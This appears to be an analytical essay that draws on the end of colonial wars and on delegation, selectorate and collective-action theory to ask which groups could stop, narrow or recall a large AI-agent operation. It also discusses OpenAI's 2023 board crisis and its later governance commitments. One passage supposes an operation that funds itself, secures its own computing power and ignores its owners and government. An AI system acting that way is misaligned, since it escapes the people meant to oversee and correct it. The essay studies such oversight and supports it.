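# Who could act as the home constituency of an AI-run operation

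## How colonial wars were ended from home

In the three decades after 1945, several colonial powers gave up wars that their armies were not losing. France left Algeria, the Netherlands left Indonesia and Portugal left its African territories because of pressure from outside the battlefield. An operation's home constituency is the people whose support it depends on, and who can therefore end it. French voters in the Algerian war are the usual example. The war depended on their sons and their taxes, and over eight years they learned a good deal about how the army was fighting it.

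Companies and governments now give large tasks to AI agents, programs that work through many steps with little supervision. Some of these tasks will run for months or years at a scale that once needed a large staff, and some will go badly. Someone may then have to stop, narrow or recall an operation that could still continue. The obvious candidates are boards, shareholders, employees, customers, regulators and voters. Colonial wars are a useful place to start because they show what such a group needs, and because scholars have argued for fifty years about why the stronger side withdrew. The group has to bear some of the losses, be able to find out what is happening and have the power to call a halt.

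### Algeria, 1954–1962

Algeria was legally part of France and had about a million European settlers. The Algerian independence movement, the National Liberation Front (FLN), began its uprising in late 1954. *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2003), by the political scientist Gil Merom, describes how lopsided the war became. France had about 57,000 troops in Algeria at the start and about 400,000 by July 1956. At its strongest, in 1958, the FLN had about 20,000 regulars inside the country and 20,000 to 30,000 badly armed auxiliaries. By 1961 about 200,000 Algerian Muslims were fighting on the French side, several times the FLN's strength.

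The French army used these numbers well. In 1957 General Jacques Massu's paratroopers destroyed the FLN's network in the city of Algiers within nine months. By 1958 the army had finished fences and minefields along the Tunisian and Moroccan borders, which cut off the fighters inside Algeria from their supplies, and in 1959 General Maurice Challe began to clear the countryside sector by sector. Ferhat Abbas, who headed the FLN's government in exile, reported in the summer of 1960 that the underground forces could not survive long without fresh troops, weapons and money. By then the commander of one of the FLN's six zones had sounded out the French about terms. The FLN could still do some fighting in the countryside until the end of the war, but it had no prospect of driving the army out.

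France could also afford the war. It took 10 to 15 percent of the general budget and contributed to a financial crisis in 1958. Charles de Gaulle came to power that year and stabilized the country's finances within about two years. State spending in Algeria peaked at 2.8 percent of GDP in 1959 and then fell as the economy grew. Between 25,000 and 30,000 French soldiers died in eight years, about a third of them in accidents. Conservative estimates put the FLN's dead at 140,000.

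Before Algeria, France had fought in Indochina with professionals, foreign legionnaires and colonial troops, and the United States had paid most of the bill. French leaders came away believing that a war without the nation behind it would be lost. So for Algeria they began to recall reservists in 1955, and in 1956 the Socialist prime minister Guy Mollet lengthened conscript service from 18 to 27 months. The public quickly took notice, and the share of people in national polls who named Algeria as the country's most important problem rose from 25 percent in December 1955 to 63 percent in April 1956. Some 400 reservists had already refused to board their train at the Gare de Lyon in Paris, and between April and June 1956 people demonstrated against the call-up in 36 of the country's departments.

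These protests faded quickly, and Merom thinks the government had planned for that. It exempted fathers and let students defer. The army put about 90 percent of its soldiers in static garrisons and left most of the attacking to 30,000 or 40,000 paratroopers, legionnaires and commandos. In the same poll of April 1956, only 12 percent named Algeria as a main problem for their family, while 46 percent named money.

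The conscripts and reservists mattered more as witnesses. Senior officials had known about torture since at least March 1955, when a colonial official, Roger Wuillaume, reported to the government that it was widespread in Algeria and recommended that it continue under "controlled conditions". The wider public learned of it mainly during and after the battle for Algiers in 1957, largely from people who had served there. Reservists described what they had seen in a published collection of 71 letters. General Jacques de Bollardière asked to leave his command rather than follow Massu's methods, then explained why in a newsweekly. Paul Teitgen, the police commissioner of Algiers, whom the Gestapo had once tortured, resigned in September 1957; he later estimated that more than 3,000 people had disappeared during the battle. Henri Alleg's account of his own torture by paratroopers sold some 65,000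 copies before the authorities seized it. The state could not easily dismiss serving generals and returning soldiers as friends of the enemy.

The Algerian war ended after a political crisis inside France. In May 1958 settlers and officers in Algiers, who feared that Paris was about to negotiate, rebelled and brought down the Fourth Republic, and de Gaulle returned to power. He moved gradually towards self-determination for Algeria. In January 1960 settlers barricaded part of Algiers and killed fourteen gendarmes. On 8 January 1961 about 75 percent of voters approved self-determination in a referendum called by de Gaulle. That April four generals seized power in Algiers, but many units refused to join them and the coup collapsed within days. French and FLN negotiators signed the Évian agreement in March 1962, and on 8 April about 91 percent of voters in metropolitan France approved it.

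Voters ended the war less directly than those majorities suggest. In January 1956 the French elected a coalition that ran on peace in Algeria, but within months its government had lengthened conscript service and called up many reservists. The referendums came at the end, when the president had already chosen retreat and wanted a mandate for it. Merom concedes that there is no direct measure of how much the campaign against torture moved the general public. In his account, the campaign convinced officers and settlers that France was about to abandon them, and they revolted. The government then had to choose between holding Algeria and keeping democracy at home. On that reading, voters made the second option the only one a French leader could survive. Conscripts also played an important part, since their refusal to follow the generals in 1961 was probably as consequential as any vote.

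### Why the stronger side gives up

Most later work builds on the explanation in Andrew Mack's *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars* (1975). Mack starts from the fact that insurgents cannot invade the stronger country, and so cannot defeat it, while the stronger country is already occupying theirs. The war is total for the insurgents but limited for the stronger country, because nobody there fears for the nation's survival.

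A war for survival takes priority over everything else. In a limited war, ministers and interest groups who want the money, men and government attention for other purposes can keep asking for them, and each year without victory strengthens their case. Soldiers see less reason to risk their lives, and the public questions the methods more freely. Mack contrasts the lack of moral outrage in wartime Britain over the firebombing of Dresden with the American protests over napalm in Vietnam, and attributes the difference to what each public thought was at stake. Eventually the quarrel over the war crowds out whatever else the government hoped to do. The insurgents need only keep fighting and inflicting losses.

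Mack points out that politics limited the number of troops in every case. At the peak of the ground war, the United States had less than a quarter of one percent of its population in Vietnam. After the Tet offensive of 1968, in which the attackers lost heavily, the government for the first time refused the army's request for more men.

A weakness of this argument is that it can explain almost any outcome. Where the stronger side won, as the Soviet Union did in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, Mack answers that it had more at stake and crushed resistance too fast for opposition to form at home. Both explanations are plausible, but nobody could have used them to predict a result, and Mack himself says he is offering a framework for case studies, not a testable model.

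Merom credits Mack's article with inspiring much of his own thinking, but he doubts that stakes and motivation can carry the explanation. The Kurds and the Tibetans had at least as much at stake as the Algerians, and they did not win. He asks instead what it is about democracies that makes them fail, and his answer has three parts:

- *Instrumental dependence* is the degree to which the state relies on society for the resources of war, chiefly soldiers.
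- *Normative difference* is the gap between the state and its liberal citizens over how much sacrifice and how much brutality are acceptable.
- *Political relevance* is the influence those citizens have over policy.

A democracy whose state depends heavily on society loses a long small war when its most influential citizens, a minority drawn largely from the educated middle class, reject what the war requires.

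To win, a state needs its public to tolerate some mix of casualties suffered and violence inflicted. The less the public tolerates of one, the more it must tolerate of the other. A government that fears casualties can use fewer soldiers or keep them out of danger, but then it must rely on heavier, less discriminating force, which offends people who object to brutality. If it hides the brutality or harasses its critics, it gives them a further grievance about democracy at home. France went through each of these steps.

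Mack and Merom disagree about why the French opposed the war in Algeria. Mack holds that opposition arose much more from the war's burden on the French than from the suffering of the Algerians. Merom finds that the French debate never centred on casualties and that people were divided over how the war was fought. The polls favour Merom, since few families reported that the war affected them. But Merom himself says self-interest mattered more in Vietnam, where student protest rose and fell with the risk of being drafted. When President Nixon withdrew the ground troops, the protests weakened, and he was able to continue and even increase the bombing until the end of the war. This suggests that moral objection alone may not stop an operation.

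How much the state depends on society also seems to affect how quickly it gives up a war. France and the United States, which shielded the sons of the middle class and used large numbers of local troops, each fought for about eight years. Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982 with conscripts and reservists drawn from all of Jewish society, including educated families, and pulled most of the way back within three years. Three wars are too few to establish a rule, and Merom claims only a partial explanation. Crooked Timber's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* (2004), a discussion of Merom's book on an academic blog, cites the American invasion of Grenada in 1983 as a case where the state depended very little on society. A government can fight a war of that size with spare professional forces, without asking for special funds, and finish before opposition has time to form.

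Ivan Arreguín-Toft (2001) offers a rival explanation in which home politics is secondary. He argues that the strong side loses when it picks the wrong strategy to counter its opponent's. A conventional army that attacks guerrillas head-on wastes its strength because they avoid open battle. Other things being equal, he expects the strong side to defeat guerrillas by using what he calls barbarism, the systematic violation of the laws of war, including murder and torture of civilians, to break the will to resist.

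Algeria is a good test, because the French army did much of this from 1957. It routinely tortured prisoners and moved perhaps a million people off their land. The strategy worked in the field, but France still left. Merom also points out that Arreguín-Toft himself warns that people at home may discover barbarism and oppose it, which makes domestic politics part of the explanation again. Part of the strategic explanation is still useful, because the match of strategies largely determines how long the weaker side can hold out, and both Mack's and Merom's mechanisms need time. A strong side that finds an effective method early may win before its own public has formed a view.

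### Wars that someone else ended

Portugal was a dictatorship, so voters had no say in the wars it had been fighting against independence movements in Angola, Mozambique and Guinea-Bissau since the early 1960s. Mack, who wrote most of his article before the regime fell, argued that in a closed political system the struggle over a limited war would be mainly within the ruling elite. He described younger technocrats who wanted a future in the European Community and knew that this required peace in Africa, while ordinary people expressed their opinion mostly by emigrating.

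On 25 April 1974 a movement of junior officers, many of them captains who had served several tours in Africa, overthrew Portugal's government. General António de Spínola, who became president, wanted at first to keep the territories in a looser union with Portugal. His government soon dropped that aim, and Portugal withdrew.

Mack was roughly right about where the war would be ended, but he did not foresee that officers would end it. They were carrying out the war and also had a professional quarrel with the government over promotions. They were not liberals who knew the war from newspapers. They could stop it because they commanded the troops and the army could not fight without them. The case also limits Merom's argument that non-democracies seldom lose small wars, and that when they do, it is mostly for military reasons. Portugal's army had not been beaten overall, though its position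 in Guinea-Bissau was poor.

In the Dutch case, the decisive group was outside the country. The Netherlands tried to recover Indonesia after the Second World War, and in December 1948 its troops captured the republic's capital and most of its leaders. A year later the Netherlands transferred sovereignty. In Mack's view, the critical factor was an American threat to cut off Marshall Plan aid, which was funding Western Europe's reconstruction, unless the Dutch reached a settlement. He does not try to separate the threat's effect from that of the continuing guerrilla war, so "critical" may be too strong. He also doubts that one can generalize about outside pressure, since it depends on who needs what from whom at the time. In 1949 the Dutch needed American money, which gave Washington leverage that the Indonesians lacked.

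A home constituency may not want a retreat. The quick colonial conquests of the nineteenth century met little opposition in Europe, and as Mack notes, success made them more popular. In August 1955, when Algerian nationalists massacred settlers around Philippeville, the French government used public outrage to call up 60,000 reservists. Mollet had called the war stupid, but after a crowd of settlers pelted him with tomatoes in Algiers in February 1956, he came round to the view that France would be nothing without Algeria. Even the Communist Party voted that March to give the administration in Algeria special powers. The settlers had the most to lose from a withdrawal, and for several years they influenced the politics of the war more than the critics in Paris did.

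### What an AI-run operation is

An AI-run operation is a large, continuing activity in which AI agents do most of the work that human staff would have done for a company or a state. Unlike a chatbot, an agent takes actions, such as running code, sending messages, placing orders or giving tasks to other agents, and it chooses each step based on the last one. A single agent booking a trip is too small to count, and so is a firm whose employees each use an assistant to draft letters. A few thousand agents handling an insurer's claims year after year would count, even if managers set the targets and a small team reviewed the difficult files.

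By Merom's measure, an AI-run operation depends very little on society for manpower. It needs money, computing hardware, electricity and a few skilled people, but no conscripts. It also produces few witnesses like the French soldiers who came home from Algeria and wrote to newspapers. The agents leave logs, but the operator usually holds these. In these respects it resembles the invasion of Grenada more than the Algerian war, except that it can last for years.

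Such operations take three forms, and the people who count as "home" differ between them.

In some operations, a frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, uses its own agents for its own work, such as writing software or running experiments. The same company builds the model, directs the agents, holds the records, and can alter the model or switch it off. Its board, investors and staff are the people closest to the operation.

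An AI operation may be run by a business customer, such as a bank, retailer or shipping line, that pays for access to a developer's model and sets agents to work in its own business. The customer chooses the task and sees the results, while the developer knows the model better and can withdraw access to it. Each company has its own owners and employees, and the customer's clients may not know which developer's model is handling their affairs.

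When a state runs the operation, a ministry, police force, intelligence service or army uses agents for work such as processing applications, watching networks or planning supplies. It may buy the model from a developer or build its own. This form is the closest to the colonial wars, because the state answers to voters and legislators and taxes pay for the work. It is also the form in which secrecy laws can most easily keep voters and legislators from learning what the agents do.

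## What makes a group a home constituency

An operation can affect many people even if nobody at home can end it. The colonial wars suggest three tests for distinguishing a home constituency from others with an interest in the operation.

A home constituency is a group that passes three tests. It passes the *cost test* if it loses something it cares about when the operation goes badly. It passes the *information test* if it learns what the operation is doing early enough to act, from a source the operator does not control. It passes the *recall test* if it can order a retreat, alone or with others, and have the order obeyed. Retreat here means stopping, narrowing or recalling an operation that could still continue. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list for advanced AI. It argues that nobody controls a system unless some person can spot serious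 trouble, object to the decision, halt the system and undo what was done, and would face consequences for failing to act.

Members of a home constituency may lose money, safety, reputation or a clear conscience because of the operation. This wide definition covers both Mack's French public, which resented the burden of the war, and Merom's educated minority, which objected to how the army fought it. It could also include anyone who merely disapproves. A reasonable test is what people give up over their objection. General de Bollardière gave up his command, which is stronger evidence than an opinion given to a pollster.

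Wars tended to continue where one of the three was missing:

- *Without cost:* American protest weakened once the ground troops came home from Vietnam, and the bombing went on.
- *Without information:* French families were already sending conscripts to Algeria in 1956, but the public argument about torture had to wait for soldiers to describe it the following year.
- *Without recall:* Most Portuguese could do little about the African wars except emigrate, and the Algerians whom the French army moved off their land could not call off the army, although they knew its methods better than anyone in Paris.

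The Dutch withdrawal from Indonesia fits less well. The United States was not fighting there, yet its threat to withhold Marshall Plan aid may have been decisive. So a group can use a power of recall without bearing much of the burden. Such a group acts for its own reasons, which may change, and the people who do bear the burden cannot count on it. These cases can illustrate a necessary condition but cannot establish one, because there are only a handful of them and scholars chose them for having ended in retreat.

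A group that passes all three tests may still decide to carry on, because stopping also does harm, as it did to the settlers in Algeria.

### Victims, auditors and people with an off switch

A victim is harmed by the operation but cannot recall it. If an insurer's AI agents wrongly refuse a claim, the claimant may lose money and know exactly what happened, but she has no say in whether the agents handle the next claim. She may become part of a constituency if a court or an election gives her that say.

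Auditors of AI systems read logs, run tests and publish what they find, but they cannot order a retreat. That falls short of accountability as Kun (2025) defines it in *Can AI be Accountable?*. In his definition, someone is accountable to a forum, meaning a person or body that judges conduct, if the forum can request information, discuss it with them and impose a sanction, and he writes that there is no accountability without the sanction.

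Kun's example of the full arrangement is Clause 61 of Magna Carta, the charter that English barons obtained from their king in 1215. The barons were to elect twenty-five of their number. If the king or his officials broke the charter, any four of the twenty-five could bring him the complaint and claim immediate redress. If he refused, the twenty-five could enforce the charter "with all their might", which Kun takes to mean military force. These barons would pass all three tests, because they were also among the landowners whose liberties the king was infringing. Kun's definition does not require a forum to be among those harmed, so a manager or a government regulator who loses nothing when the AI does harm can also be a forum.

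Auditors still matter a great deal to a constituency because it often has no other way to learn what the operation is doing. Kun notes that a forum can often get detailed information only if the party it is judging cooperates. An auditor who sees only the logs the operator chooses to hand over does not help a group pass the information test.

Someone who can shut down the operation, such as a night-duty engineer who can suspend the agents' accounts, may lose nothing if it continues. The engineer may even have a reason not to stop it, since she could lose her job for stopping a profitable operation by mistake and will probably keep it if she lets a harmful one run. The Portuguese captains were unusual in having both the power to stop the war and a stake in it.

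"Stakeholder" is a much wider term. In management writing it usually means anyone who affects an organization or is affected by it, so it covers all of these people along with suppliers, competitors and neighbours. A list of stakeholders is useful for deciding whom a company should consult, but of little use for identifying who could make it stop.

### How an order gets from the top to the bottom

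The people who pay for an operation seldom run it. Voters elect legislators, legislators support a government, and ministers direct officials. In a company, the owners elect a board, the board appoints managers, and the managers set AI agents to work. A series like this, in which each party acts for the one before it, is called a chain of delegation.

Strøm (2000), in *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, analyses parliamentary government in this way. A later book of the same title compares 17 West European democracies at four stages of delegation: from voters to their representatives, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, within the cabinet, and from ministers to civil servants. Strøm uses agency theory, the branch of economics that studies people who act on behalf of others. It deals with two main problems: *adverse selection*, the danger of choosing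 the wrong person, and *moral hazard*, the danger that the person chosen will do something else when nobody is watching.

Strøm thinks parliamentary government may be particularly good at handling adverse selection but is less sure that it can cure moral hazard. He lists ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among its weaknesses. AI-run operations probably have a similar problem. A company can test a model at length before deploying it, but watching several thousand copies work through the night is harder, and the chain of delegation grows longer when some agents assign tasks to others.

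A message can be lost at any link in the chain. Suppose a chain has four links and each passes on a serious warning nine times out of ten. If the failures are independent, the warning reaches the top about 66 percent of the time. If the order to stop must then come down through the same four links with the same reliability, the whole process works about 43 percent of the time. These figures are only an illustration, but they show why a source outside the chain is so valuable. When French reservists published their letters, the news reached voters without passing through the army or the ministries.

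### Whose support the people in charge need

Leaders of a government or a company need the support of only some people. *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues, 2002) distinguishes two groups that matter. The *selectorate* is everyone with a formal say in choosing the leader. The *winning coalition* is the smallest part of the selectorate whose support keeps the leader in office. In a modern democracy the selectorate is the electorate, while in a one-party state it may be the senior party members and officers.

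A leader can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and bribes, which go only to them, or with public goods, such as the rule of law, which benefit everybody. In an example from Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors, a leader has $1,000 to spend. If she spends it all on a public good, everyone in the country gets a benefit worth $20. If she needs only ten supporters, she can pay each of them $100, and they will prefer the money. If she needs a hundred, she can pay each only $10, and they will prefer the public good. With fifty supporters, the two are worth the same. Ending a harmful operation is a public good in this sense, so a leader who needs few supporters has less reason to do it, especially if the operation pays for their private goods.

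The size of the selectorate also matters. Someone who deserts the leader for a challenger risks being dropped once the challenger takes power. In the model, the chance of keeping a place is the size of the winning coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. A deserter has an even chance if a coalition of ten is drawn from twenty people, but only one chance in a hundred if it is drawn from a thousand, so in the larger group she will tolerate a good deal from the present leader. The model also assumes that the leader falls only if she loses her winning coalition and the challenger has assembled his own. People who object to an operation therefore need an alternative leader to support.

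A leader who answers to a large coalition may escalate a war first and withdraw only when escalation has failed. Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (1999) argue in *An Institutional Explanation of the Democratic Peace* that democratic leaders are more inclined than autocrats to put extra resources into a war, because their survival in office depends more on successful policy. Mollet did roughly this when he lengthened conscript service.

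The winning coalition can also be hard to count. In a parliamentary system with two parties and single-member districts, a prime minister needs about half the votes in about half the districts. *Building Blocks of Politics*, an overview of selectorate theory on the website LessWrong, therefore puts the winning coalition at a quarter of the voters, or less where there are more parties. *Power Tool or Dull Blade?*, a critique of the theory, casts doubt on how useful the selectorate and the winning coalition are as concepts in authoritarian systems where formal rules for changing leaders are missing or have no effect. Companies usually have such rules, so the concepts may fit companies better than they fit many dictatorships.

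### Leaving, complaining and doing nothing

Members of a selectorate can vote a leader out. Other people can put pressure on an organization in two ways, which the economist Albert Hirschman called *exit* and *voice* in a 1970 book. Exit means leaving, as when a customer changes supplier or an employee resigns. Voice means staying and trying to change the organization.

Hirschman came to the idea by asking why Nigeria's railways performed so badly when they faced competition from trucks. His answer, as The Conference Board's *Exit, Voice, and Albert O. Hirschman* recounts, was that the customers who were "the most aroused and potentially most vocal" could send their goods by truck, and once they did, the railways no longer had to listen to them. Exit can therefore weaken voice when the customers most likely to complain are the ones who leave.

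Exit and voice also differ in how much effort they take and how much they reveal. In a later essay, *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty*, Hirschman wrote that voice takes time, effort and sometimes money, whereas he had generally treated exit as costless except where people feel loyalty. A firm that loses customers may not know why they left, whereas *Models of Man and Models of Policy*, an article that applies Hirschman's scheme to public policy, describes voice as "rich in information". If enough customers leave, an operation may shrink without anyone understanding what was wrong with it. A complaint can identify the agents, the task and the harm, but someone has to take the trouble to make it. Tufts University's *Exit, Voice and Loyalty* adds that it is a sign of oppression when people, whom this report would call victims, can neither leave nor speak up.

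Very often people neither leave nor complain, even when they would all gain from a change. The economist Mancur Olson gives the classic explanation in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He argues that rational, self-interested people in a large group will not voluntarily act for the group's common interest, because each knows that her own effort will make no noticeable difference and that she will share in the benefit anyway if others succeed. He argues that this holds even if everyone in the group wants the same thing and agrees on how to get it.

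Small groups are different, because one member may gain enough to make the effort worthwhile even if no one else helps. Olson argues that managers control large companies, even though shareholders have the legal power to dismiss them, because the typical shareholder would probably fail to remove bad managers, and if she succeeded, nearly all of the gain would go to other shareholders. He ends the book with large groups that have no effective organization, including taxpayers, consumers and the "multitudes with an interest in peace", who have no lobby to match the lobbies of groups that may gain from war.

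The political scientist E. E. Schattschneider saw the same pattern in American tariffs in the 1930s. *Concentrated Benefits and Dispersed Costs*, an economics newsletter, quotes his remark that "equal stakes do not produce equal pressures". He argued that the interests for and against the tariff were about equal in theory, but Congress heard almost entirely from those in favour.

Olson describes several ways a group can still act collectively. Organizers can offer a *selective incentive*, a benefit that goes only to those who take part, and friends can shame one another into helping. Econlib, an online economics library, stresses that Olson said only that organizers have to find some such incentive, not that collective action must fail. Others have read him as making a stronger claim. Ostrom, a political scientist who studied how communities manage shared resources, notes that his argument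 became known as the "zero contribution thesis".

Olson says his theory is not particularly useful for studying philanthropic and religious groups. This exception matters because many of the French who campaigned against torture were acting for other people and had little to gain. Self-interest therefore sets a minimum for how much opposition to expect, but it is hard to know whether conscience will add enough to it.

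### When leaders pay for backing down

The theory of *audience costs*, which the political scientist James Fearon described in 1994, sounds similar to this one but points in the opposite direction. A leader who makes a public threat in an international crisis and then backs down looks weak or unreliable to people at home, and they may punish him for it. The penalty grows as the crisis escalates. Foreign governments know this, so they have more reason to believe a public threat from a leader who would be punished heavily for abandoning it.

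A home constituency can make a leader retreat, whereas the audience Fearon describes punishes him for retreating. The same voters can do both. An operation that leaders have promoted publicly will be harder to call off than one they started quietly, even when the losses are the same. A chief executive who has told investors that AI agents will run half the company has something to lose by withdrawing them. De Gaulle's 1961 referendum may have made withdrawal politically easier for him, since voters who had approved Algerian self-determination could not easily blame him for granting it.

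### An invented example

In an example with invented figures, a company uses AI agents to run an operation that brings its owners $100 million a year and does $300 million of harm. The owners bear $60 million of that harm through refunds, fines and lost business. The other $240 million falls on 60 million residents as small overcharges and wasted time, at $4 each.

| | Gain per year | Harm per year | Result |
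|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $100m | $60m | $40m better off |
| 60 million residents | none | $240m | $240m worse off, or $4 each |
| Everyone together | $100m | $300m | $200m worse off |

Stopping would bring a net gain of $200 million a year, but it would cost the owners $40 million, so they continue. In principle, the residents could pay the owners a little over $40 million to stop, with each resident giving about 67 cents to avoid a loss of $4. But a resident who doesn't contribute gets the same benefit if the others pay, and if they don't, she hasn't wasted her 67 cents. No one has reason to spend $1 million on a campaign that would save her $4, either.

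The owners bear a fifth of the harm and will want to stop once their share passes $100 million, a third of the total. A law requiring the company to compensate residents for a little more than $40 million of their losses would achieve this, and residents would not need to organize after it passed.

The result would also change if the harm were concentrated. If the same $240 million fell on 24 shipping firms, each would lose $10 million a year. Any one of them would gain by paying for the whole $1 million campaign if the campaign had a better than one in ten chance of stopping the operation that year.

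The owners may be scattered too. Suppose their share of the harm rises to $120 million, so the operation costs them a net $20 million a year. If a million shareholders hold equal stakes, each loses $20 a year and has no more reason to fight the managers than a resident has. A pension fund with a tenth of the shares would lose $2 million a year and would probably ask to meet the managers.

If the owners' share stays at $120 million but $70 million of it comes as lawsuits that reach the company only after five years, the accounts until then show $100 million coming in and $50 million of harm. The owners believe they are making $50 million a year, so they carry on. They pass the cost test and the recall test but fail the information test.

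A resident is in a worse position, because she may have to read for an evening to discover that she is losing $4, and she has little reason to do that. A newspaper investigation could spare her the reading, but it would help only if she could then act on the findings with as little effort.

Voting takes little enough effort that many people will do it. Olson argues that people hardly notice effort or expense below a certain threshold, and compares it to the light pressure of a handshake, which causes no pain. He cites Samuel Johnson's remark that the English would not pay twenty shillings to bring back the exiled Stuart kings, but would vote for their return by twenty to one. If all 60 million residents could vote on this operation alone, and knew what it cost them, they would end it. In a general election, they would have to weigh that $4 a year alongside taxes, schools and every other issue.

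The outcome then depends on the size of the winning coalition. Suppose the owners pay the government $20 million a year in licence fees, which ministers can spend on their supporters. If ministers need the support of a thousand people, they can give each one $20,000, and the operation continues. If they need a quarter of the residents, or 15 million people, they can give each only $1.33, which does not make up for a loss of $4. The payment equals the loss when the coalition has five million people.

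The final case leaves the fees aside and assumes that 55 million of the residents live abroad. The other five million live in the deploying state, from whose territory and under whose law the company directs the operation. The harm at home is $60 million to the owners and $20 million to residents, less than the $100 million gain. The owners could pay each resident at home $5 a year, for a total of $25 million, and still be $15 million ahead. With that payment, everyone who could vote to stop the operation would be better off if it continued, while people abroad would bear $220 million of harm a year. Even perfectly informed voters would not force a retreat unless some of them cared about what was happening to foreigners.

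### When there is nobody to withdraw support

All of this assumes that the operation needs something people can refuse to give. An AI-run operation can do without conscripts, but its investors, customers, suppliers and skilled staff can still withdraw their support, and so can a government whose permission it needs.

Dependence varies in degree, and an operation may depend on very few people. It may need thirty engineers and one contract for computing power, but the engineers and the computing company may not be the people who bear the harm. If a profitable operation stops needing new investment, investors can no longer end it by withholding money, but they keep any votes they hold. A ministry that replaces most of its officials with AI agents no longer has to worry that those officials will refuse an order.

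An operation that could earn its own income, obtain its own computing power and keep running regardless of what its owners or government decided would have no home constituency in the sense used here. The generals who seized Algiers in 1961 failed partly because their conscripts would not follow them. If their army had not needed French soldiers, money or supplies, they could have ignored the referendum. People could still try to end such an operation by cutting its power or seizing its machines, but they would have to defeat it as an enemy would, since they would have no support to withdraw.

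## Boards of directors and the people who appoint them

A company's board of directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. Delaware law, which governs most large American companies, puts the whole business under the board's direction. If a company's AI agents are doing harm and its managers want to continue, the board can overrule the managers without anyone's permission. No other group inside a company has as clear a legal power to order a withdrawal.

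Boards do less well on the other two tests. An outside director, one who does not work for the company, earns a fee and perhaps some shares. She risks her reputation, but the company normally buys insurance that pays if shareholders sue her. The chief executive usually sits on the board too and has much more to lose, but she often started the operation.

Directors also learn most of what they know from the managers they supervise, so they can miss serious problems. In 2015 three people died in a listeria outbreak spread by products from Blue Bell, an American ice-cream maker, and the company recalled everything it had sold. Shareholders alleged that managers had seen positive listeria tests for two years while the board held no regular discussion of food safety. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) the Delaware Supreme Court let their lawsuit proceed because, on the facts alleged, the directors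 had made no effort to set up a system that would bring them such news. A board that sets up a reporting system in good faith has usually met its duty, even if the system misses something.

How much a board can stop depends on who runs the operation. A frontier developer's directors can halt the agents and withdraw the model, but a business customer's directors can only halt the agents. A ministry has no board, so a minister fills that role.

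### OpenAI, November 2023

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. It later set up a company to raise money from investors, but the nonprofit's board governed both and had no duty to increase shareholders' profits. According to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, the chief executive, Sam Altman, had helped design this structure so that OpenAI could build powerful AI without pressure from the market.

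On Friday 17 November 2023, four of the six directors dismissed Altman. They announced that he had not been consistently candid with them and gave no examples. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news minutes before the public did. Greg Brockman, whom the directors also removed as board chairman, resigned that evening.

Investors spent the weekend pressing for Altman's return. Mira Murati, whom the directors had made interim chief executive, took his side, so on Sunday night they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming company Twitch. On Monday Microsoft offered Altman and Brockman jobs leading a new research group. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, also signed, though he had voted as a director to dismiss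 Altman.

Altman was back within five days. Sutskever, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley left the board, and only Adam D'Angelo remained of the four who had dismissed him.

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman. WilmerHale, the law firm that investigated for OpenAI, concluded in March 2024 that they had acted within their discretion, though it also found that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. But to keep OpenAI running, the directors needed its researchers to come to work and Microsoft to keep supplying computing power. Both preferred Altman, and the directors had no alternative leader whom they would accept. In the terms of selectorate theory, four directors were formally the winning coalition, but Altman in practice needed the support of the staff and the main investor.

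The costs of the dismissal fell mostly on people other than the directors. Employees held valuable shares, and many were about to sell some of them at a price that valued the company at more than $80 billion. The independent directors held no shares. According to the staff letter, they had told OpenAI's leaders that allowing the company to be destroyed would be consistent with its mission. They may have read their duties correctly, but the statement can't have reassured anyone with savings in the company.

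Toner said in a 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, and that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The directors in turn told staff and investors almost nothing. Toner explained that they had kept their plan secret because they expected Altman to do everything he could to undermine it. Secrecy allowed them to act, but it also meant they had no allies on Monday morning. The French officers who objected to torture, by contrast, had published what they knew, so the public could judge it.

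The case has limits as a guide to AI-run operations. WilmerHale found that the dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety, so the directors were trying to enforce one unwelcome order rather than halt a dangerous system. OpenAI's staff were also indispensable in 2023 because they did the research themselves. Where agents do most of the work, a threat of mass resignation should matter less. That would help a board that wanted to stop an operation, but it would equally help a chief executive who defied the board and kept control of the agents' accounts.

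### What OpenAI promised the attorneys general

In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects alongside shareholders' returns. OpenAI's nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, and Microsoft held about 27 percent. The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them at any time.

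State attorneys general oversee charities in the United States, so OpenAI needed two of them not to object: Kathleen Jennings in Delaware, where it is incorporated, and Rob Bonta in California, where it has its offices. Both obtained commitments from OpenAI, Jennings in a statement of no objection and Bonta in a memorandum of understanding. The most important commitment concerns the Safety and Security Committee, a small group of directors who review how OpenAI develops and releases its models. Under Jennings's statement, the committee can, at least on paper, require safety measures, including halting a release, even if the release would otherwise meet OpenAI's own risk thresholds.

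Other commitments support that power. On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. The committee belongs to the Foundation, and its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend meetings of the company's board but is not a member. OpenAI must also notify the attorneys general of significant changes to its governance.

The committee is weaker than this sounds for three reasons. First, when the new structure took effect, the Foundation's directors were nearly the same people as the company's, so the board was largely overseeing itself. Second, the committee's explicit power to halt covers releases, but a developer's largest AI-run operation may be internal and never be released. OpenAI's pauses of 2026, for instance, mostly concerned training and internal use. The committee's power to require safety measures probably covers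 such work, but the wording is less direct. Third, the Foundation's directors choose their own successors, and its shares are the main source of money for its charitable work, so it would lose a great deal from a long halt.

Oversight by the attorneys general is the clearest improvement on 2023. They are outside OpenAI and can take the company to court if it breaks an undertaking. In 2023 the directors had no such official to turn to.

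### Anthropic's five classes of share

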